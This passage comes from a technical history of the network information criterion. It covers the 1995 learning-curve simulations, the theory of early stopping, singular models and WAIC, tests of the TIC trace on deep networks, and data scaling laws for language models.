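The 1992 and 1994 papers on NIC were theoretical. In *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves* (1995), Müller, Finke and colleagues, including Murata and Amari, tested the law behind the criterion on a CM5 parallel computer. Their main network had 108 weights and thresholds, with eight inputs, eight hidden units and four outputs that gave the probabilities of four classes.

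They randomly chose a teacher network with the same architecture as the students, so the model was faithful, and drew each class label according to the teacher's probabilities. They then trained student networks on up to 32,768 examples until the training error reached a local minimum, and measured the generalization error on 100,000 new examples. They averaged the results over 128 to 512 training sets of each size.

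If we plot the generalization error against 1/t, the law H₀ + m/(2t) gives a straight line with a slope of 54. For large t, Müller and colleagues measured 57 when training started from the teacher's weights and 56 when it started from random ones. Random starts more often ended in poorer local minima, so the error was higher even though the slope was almost the same. Other networks gave similar results:

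| Inputs, hidden units, outputs | Parameters | Predicted slope | Measured slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 4, 4 | 88 | 44 | 47 |
| 8, 8, 4 | 108 | 54 | 57 |
| 16, 8, 4 | 172 | 86 | 98 |
| 16, 10, 4 | 212 | 106 | 104 |

Three of the four slopes are within about 7 per cent of the prediction, and the third is 14 per cent too high.

The law failed with fewer examples. For the 108-parameter network, the slope at small t was only 24, as if the network had 48 parameters, and the curve changed sharply near t = 400. Müller and colleagues attributed this to the hidden units being interchangeable. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged, so each student unit could come to match any teacher unit. With few examples, the student units did not settle into separate roles, and the network used only part of its capacity. A measure of how well the student's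 units matched the teacher's rose from 0.35 at t = 100 to 0.9 at t = 8,000.

Between about 500 and 3,000 examples, the error was higher than the law predicts and fell faster than 1/t. Adding a term proportional to 1/t² gave a good fit. The law held without that term only above about 3,000 examples, or 28 per parameter. For the 212-parameter network this threshold was about 5,000 examples, and Müller and colleagues expected that for large enough networks it would exceed the 32,768 examples they could simulate.

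They warned that model selection criteria were likely to perform weakly because such criteria assume a smooth learning curve and do not account for the sharp change or the faster decline. With a thousand training examples, even the 121-parameter network had only about eight per parameter, far fewer than the 28 at which the law began to hold. The simulations measured the generalization error of networks with the right architecture, so they did not test NIC's choices directly. A direct test would compare networks of several sizes and check whether the one with the lowest NIC score predicted best.

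### Early stopping

Many engineers instead controlled overfitting by early stopping. They set aside some examples as a validation set, trained on the rest and stopped when the validation error began to rise. In 1997, Amari and colleagues studied how much this helps and how many examples to set aside. Their theory applies to faithful stochastic machines trained with entropic loss on a large number of examples.

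Near the end of training, the weights approach θ̂ along a nearly straight line, in coordinates where the Fisher matrix is the identity. The best place to stop is the point on this line closest to the true parameter θ₀. In half the cases, the line approaches θ̂ from the side facing away from θ₀, so the distance to θ₀ keeps falling until training ends, and stopping early would only leave the weights farther from θ₀. In the other half, the line passes closest to θ₀ before it reaches θ̂. With many parameters, however, the line is usually almost perpendicular to the direction from θ̂ to θ₀, so the closest point is very near θ̂.

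Averaging over all directions, Amari and colleagues found that perfect stopping reduces the mean squared distance to θ₀ from m/t to (m − ½)/t, which is equivalent to removing half a parameter. For the 108-parameter network, this lowers the excess loss by less than half a per cent, and achieving this requires knowing exactly when to stop.

A validation set only estimates the right moment, and it takes examples away from training. If a share r of the examples goes to validation, the average generalization error is

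H₀ + (2m − 1)/(4(1 − r)t) + 1/(4rt)

The second term grows as the training set shrinks, and the third grows as the validation set shrinks. Their sum is smallest when r = 1/(1 + √(2m − 1)), which is close to 1/√(2m) for large m. With 100 parameters, the best validation share is about 7 per cent. Even then, the excess loss is about 14 per cent higher than after training to convergence on all the examples.

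Amari and colleagues tested this on the same 108-parameter architecture, with 128 to 256 trials for each setting. They compared early stopping, using several different shares of the data for validation, with training to the end on all the data and with stopping when error on 50,000 extra examples was lowest. Above about 30 examples per parameter, training to the end on all the data was best, and smaller validation shares did better than larger ones. With fewer examples per parameter, early stopping greatly improved generalization.

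Their explanation for the improvement concerns the starting weights. The theory treats the starting point as infinitely far away compared with the distance between θ̂ and θ₀. With fewer examples, θ̂ is typically farther from θ₀, and the starting point is no longer distant by comparison. Suppose it is a distance D from θ₀, and θ̂ is a distance s from θ₀ in a perpendicular direction, as is typical with many parameters. The closest point on the line between them then has a squared distance from θ₀ of

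s² × D²/(D² + s²)

Stopping there halves the excess loss if D equals s, but saves only 1 per cent if D is ten times s. Since s² is about m/t, the benefit disappears as the number of examples grows. Amari and colleagues offered their geometric argument as a sketch, because training paths are curved when t is moderate and treating them as straight is then only approximate.

When there are about as many examples as parameters or fewer, they suggested regularization or k-fold cross-validation, which uses every example for validation once, rather than a single validation set, because splitting such a small sample wastes too much information. For the intermediate range, they offered the formula for the validation share as a rule of thumb and described NIC as the same kind of guideline.

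## Singular models and deep networks, 1993 to 2026

Calculating NIC requires the inverse of Q, the mean matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and Q has no inverse when a network has a redundant hidden unit. Hagiwara, Toda and Usui raised this objection in 1993. They had used AIC to choose the size of multilayer networks, found that it worked poorly, and traced the failure to redundant units. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006), in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, credit them with noticing the problem first.

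In a network with one hidden unit and output v·tanh(w·x), the input weights w have no effect if the output weight v is zero, so the loss is flat in every direction that changes only w. Likewise, v has no effect if w is zero. If two hidden units have identical input weights, only the sum of their output weights matters. In each case a continuous set of parameter settings gives the same machine, which makes the model singular. Swapping two different hidden units also leaves the machine unchanged, but this only produces separate copies of the best setting, and the loss can still curve upwards in every direction around each copy.

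Redundant units are common when NIC is used to choose the number of hidden units. NIC is restricted to comparing nested models, and if ten hidden units are enough, the best eleven-unit network has one redundant unit. Q is therefore singular in the comparison that should show when to stop adding units.

### The limiting value of the trace

Murata and colleagues replied that a limiting value of tr(GQ⁻¹) should serve where the inverse doesn't exist. We can test this on a simple model whose output is

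a(b₁e₁(x) + … + b_N e_N(x))

Here e₁ to e_N are fixed, uncorrelated functions of the input with mean square 1. The number a acts like an output weight and the numbers b like input weights. If the teacher's output is only noise of variance 1, every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is correct.

One way to take a limit is to add weight decay of strength α, which makes the curvature positive in every direction. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025) show in *Flatness After All?* that as α goes to zero, the decay-adjusted count of parameters tends to the rank of the matrix of second derivatives, which is the number of directions in which the loss curves. In the simple model, however, this rank is N if only b is zero, 1 if only a is zero, and 0 if both are.

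The limiting value also depends on the order of the limits, and can be 0 or N for the same model and teacher. Shoham and colleagues let t grow first and then reduce α. With α fixed, decay holds all the weights at exactly zero once t is well above N/α², so the model fits no noise and the gap between the two errors disappears. If α goes to zero first, the products ab₁ to ab_N can take any values, training fits N free coefficients, and the gap is N/t.

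Even when the trace has a well-defined limit, it can underestimate the gap between training error and error on new data, because it depends only on the loss near the trained weights. Suppose a redundant unit can produce any one of ten uncorrelated functions, multiplied by an output weight, and the teacher's output is again only noise. Fitting one function chosen in advance would lower the training error by 1/(2t) on average. But training picks the function that best matches the noise, which lowers the training error by about 3.8/(2t) and raises the error on new data by the same amount. The gap is therefore about 3.8/t, while the trace at the chosen function gives 1/t. A real hidden unit's function varies continuously with its input weights, so those weights also contribute to the trace, but the distant alternative functions still do not.

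### Bayesian learning near a singularity

A teacher is rarely an exact member of the smaller model. Watanabe and Amari studied teachers close to it in *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine* (2002). They used the same simple model but gave the teacher a weak signal of size Δ/√t, which shrinks as data accumulate so that it stays about equally hard to detect. They compared a Bayesian learner using this model with ordinary linear regression on N coefficients, which follows the regular law H₀ ± N/(2t).

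When Δ is zero, the Bayesian learner's excess error is only 1/(2t), whatever N is. The symmetry between the two errors also breaks. For N = 2, their formulas put the generalization error 0.5/t above the entropy and the training error about 0.9/t below it. The gap is then 1.4/t instead of the regular 2/t. For large Δ they found

generalization error ≈ H₀ + [N − (N − 1)(N − 3)/Δ²]/(2t)

training error ≈ H₀ − [N − (N − 1)²/Δ²]/(2t)

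Both formulas approach the regular law as Δ grows. With N = 6 and Δ = 10, for example, the bracketed terms are 5.85 and 5.75.

Whether the singularity helps depends on N. For N = 2, the learner does worse than ordinary regression when Δ is above 2.8. For N = 3, it does worse only when Δ is between 3.8 and 6.8. In their calculations for N from 4 to 6, it did better at every Δ. For any larger N, the large-Δ formula shows that it also does better when Δ is large.

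This happens because of the prior. The output is small whenever either a or b is small, so a smooth prior over the two concentrates probability on outputs near zero. This biases the learner towards zero output, which reduces the noise it fits but also shrinks a real signal. The noise reduction outweighs the shrinkage when there are many coefficients to estimate. Watanabe and Amari suggested exploiting this by adding a redundant multiplier to a linear model with at least four coefficients and using Bayesian estimation.

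They also found a problem with choosing the model that gives the data the highest probability, averaged over the model's prior. For any fixed Δ, this rule selects the zero-output model with certainty as t grows, even when Δ² is far above N and the larger model predicts better.

These results do not directly measure NIC's error, since NIC scores a single trained network and not a Bayesian average. In 2006 Amari and colleagues also covered trained networks, and concluded that AIC and two related criteria, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) and minimum description length (MDL), are not valid at a singularity. All three assume that the parameter estimate is roughly normal with a covariance given by the inverse Fisher matrix, but at a singularity that inverse doesn't exist and the estimate is not normal even for large t. The classical theory still applies when the true parameter is far enough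 from any singularity. Even then, training can pass close to a singularity and stall there for a long time.

### Watanabe's learning coefficient and WAIC

Sumio Watanabe replaced m/2 in the Bayesian learning curve with a learning coefficient λ, making the excess error λ/t. By the same volume argument that gave the regular law, the parameter settings whose expected loss is within 1/t of the minimum occupy a share of the prior proportional to 1/t^λ, apart from logarithmic factors. In a regular model, each parameter contributes a factor of 1/√t, so λ is m/2. In the simple model with a zero-output teacher, the prior probability of an output within a distance r of zero is proportional to r rather than r^N. Since r is about 1/√t, λ is ½.

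The user can't simply put λ in place of m/2 in a penalty, because λ depends on the unknown teacher. Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) avoids this by estimating the gap from the posterior distribution. On the same scale as NIC, it is

WAIC = Bayesian training error + V/t

The user can calculate V without inverting a matrix by drawing many parameter settings from the posterior, computing the variance of log p(y|x, θ) across them for each training example, and adding up these variances.

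In a regular model, V reduces to the trace in TIC because the posterior is roughly normal around θ̂ with covariance Q⁻¹/t. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i, the posterior variance of that loss is about gᵢᵀQ⁻¹gᵢ/t, and the variances for all t examples sum to tr(ĜQ̂⁻¹). In the singular example with N = 2 and Δ = 0, V averages 1.4 for large t, which matches the true gap.

Sampling the posterior of a large network is difficult. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2025), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, made λ easier to estimate by studying only the region around one trained network. They sample nearby weights and measure how far the average loss rises above the loss at the trained weights. This measure of complexity remains meaningful when Q is singular, but it does not by itself give the gap between the network's training and generalization errors.

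### The trace in deep networks

Experiments on deep networks have mostly returned to the simpler trace. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2020), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature*, knew of no earlier test of TIC on such networks. They shrank images to 7 × 7 grey pixels so they could compute the full matrices, and discarded directions in which the curvature was very small. Across five small architectures and three image collections, the trace predicted the gap much better than curvature alone. However, they computed the matrices on test data, which NIC is meant to make unnecessary.

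Training data are a poor substitute for new data once a network fits them almost perfectly, because the gradients on the training examples nearly vanish, and so does Ĝ. Thomas and colleagues had found that G and Q are nearly proportional late in training. Shoham and colleagues used this to split the trace into a decay-adjusted count of parameters and a ratio that compares the network's actual errors with the uncertainty of its predictions. If a network gives the right class at least 99 per cent probability on every training example, the ratio on those examples is at most 0.02. On new data, it would be about 1 for a well-calibrated network and can be far higher for one that makes confident mistakes. If computed from the training data, NIC's estimate of overfitting would therefore be close to zero even for a badly overfitted network.

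The count of parameters is easier to estimate. In Shoham and colleagues' experiments on three small architectures, the count's rank correlation with the gap was 0.84 using training data alone, compared with 0.28 for total curvature. Weight decay varied between the runs and also appears in the formula for the count, so it may directly produce some of this correlation.

Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, argue that TIC becomes valid again for very wide networks. Each weight in such a network moves so little during training that the output is almost linear in the weights:

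f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ_start) + ∇f(x, θ_start) · (θ − θ_start)

For each pair of inputs, the neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights. In the NTK regime, this kernel stays almost constant, and training behaves like linear regression with a solution fixed by the starting weights.

They trained more than 5,000 networks in 15 combinations of architecture and data, using the number of parameters per training example as a rough guide to the NTK regime. For large networks they used only the diagonals of the matrices or the ratio of their traces, since the exact calculation for even a small image network, ResNet-8, would need about 200 terabytes of memory. These are some of the rank correlations between the trace ratio and the gap:

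| Network | Images | Parameters per example | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers | Shrunken digits | 0.02 | −0.63 |
| Two layers | Shrunken digits | 0.09 | −0.46 |
| Six layers | Digits | 2.5 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-8 | Photographs, 10 classes | 123 | 0.91 |
| VGG-16 | Photographs, 10 classes | 3,358 | 0.90 |

The pattern is the reverse of what the classical theory suggests. The three-layer network had about 50 examples per parameter, yet the correlation was negative, and using the full matrices only changed it to −0.62. Part of the reason may be that each correlation is across training runs of a single architecture with different settings, such as the learning rate, whereas NIC was designed to compare networks of different sizes. In the regular theory, all runs that reach the minimum have the same gap, so a correlation across such runs mostly reflects differences in how training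 went.

In their proof, Naganuma and colleagues infer that the Fisher matrix is invertible because it shares its eigenvalues with the kernel, but the two matrices share only their nonzero eigenvalues. When a network has thousands of parameters per example, the Fisher matrix computed from those examples must also have many zero eigenvalues, so it cannot be inverted. The high correlations are therefore better evidence for the method than the proof is.

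They estimated the trace from validation data and trained without batch normalization or data augmentation, both common in practice. The trace ratio also leaves out the number of parameters. Shoham and colleagues found that it severely underestimates the gap, so a user can't add it to the training error as NIC requires, though it may help to rank training runs.

A second benchmark gave much weaker results. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, trained three kinds of image network on clean photographs and tested them on clean, corrupted and slightly perturbed ones. They changed one training setting at a time and checked how well each measure ranked the resulting networks by accuracy gap. A score of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. A diagonal approximation to TIC's penalty scored −0.01 on clean images, 0.16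 on corrupted images and 0.23 on perturbed ones. Sharpness, the rise in loss after a small uphill step in the weights, scored higher on all three, at 0.13, 0.19 and 0.29.

On clean images, TIC's penalty scored near zero overall, but it scored 0.32 when only the learning rate changed and −0.23 when only the weight decay changed. On corrupted images, most of its success came from one architecture, which scored 0.33, while the other two averaged about 0.07. The derivations of TIC and NIC give no reason to expect better results on corrupted images, because both criteria assume that new examples come from the same source as the training set.

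### Slower learning curves in large networks

Language models improve far more slowly with data than 1/t. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that when data are the limiting factor, loss is inversely proportional to the amount of training text raised to the power 0.095. Ten times as much text then lowers the loss by about 20 per cent. They fitted no constant for the unpredictability of the text, which makes the exponent look smaller. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) included such a constant in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and got an exponent of 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the same data in *Chinchilla Scaling* and got about 0.37. Even at 0.37, cutting the data-dependent part of the loss to a tenth takes about 500 times as much text, compared with ten times under the 1/t law.

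Marcus Hutter gave a simple mechanism for such curves in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021). Suppose the world contains endlessly many distinct facts, and the learner can answer a question about a fact only after seeing it once. If fact i comes up with probability pᵢ, the expected error after t examples is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᵗ over all facts. Let pᵢ be proportional to 1/i^(1+s), so that a few facts are common and most are rare. After t examples the learner has probably seen the facts with pᵢ above about 1/t, which are roughly the first t^(1/(1+s)). The total probability of the remaining facts, and therefore the error, falls as

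t^(−s/(1+s))

With s = 0.59 the exponent is 0.37. This learner makes no estimation errors on facts it has seen. Its error falls slowly because there are always more facts to learn, so the number of parameters worth fitting grows with the data. Amari's laws instead hold the number of parameters m fixed while the number of examples t grows much larger than m. If Hutter's world had only finitely many facts, the error would eventually fall much faster than a power law.

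Hoffmann and colleagues recommended training large language models on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, contrary to Naganuma and colleagues' suggestion that these models, like their own wide image networks, have many more parameters than training examples. That ratio is close to the 28 examples per parameter at which the law began to hold in the 1995 simulations, but tokens in running text are not independent examples. The simulated network also had only 108 parameters and a teacher of exactly the same form. A language model has no such teacher, and redundant units and other symmetries give it a continuum of equally good parameter settings, whereas the derivation assumes a unique optimum.

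The derivation also assumes training to the minimum of the training error, but large language models are usually trained on most of their text only once. The loss on each new batch, measured before the weights are updated on that batch, is therefore already an estimate of the generalization error and needs almost none of NIC's correction.
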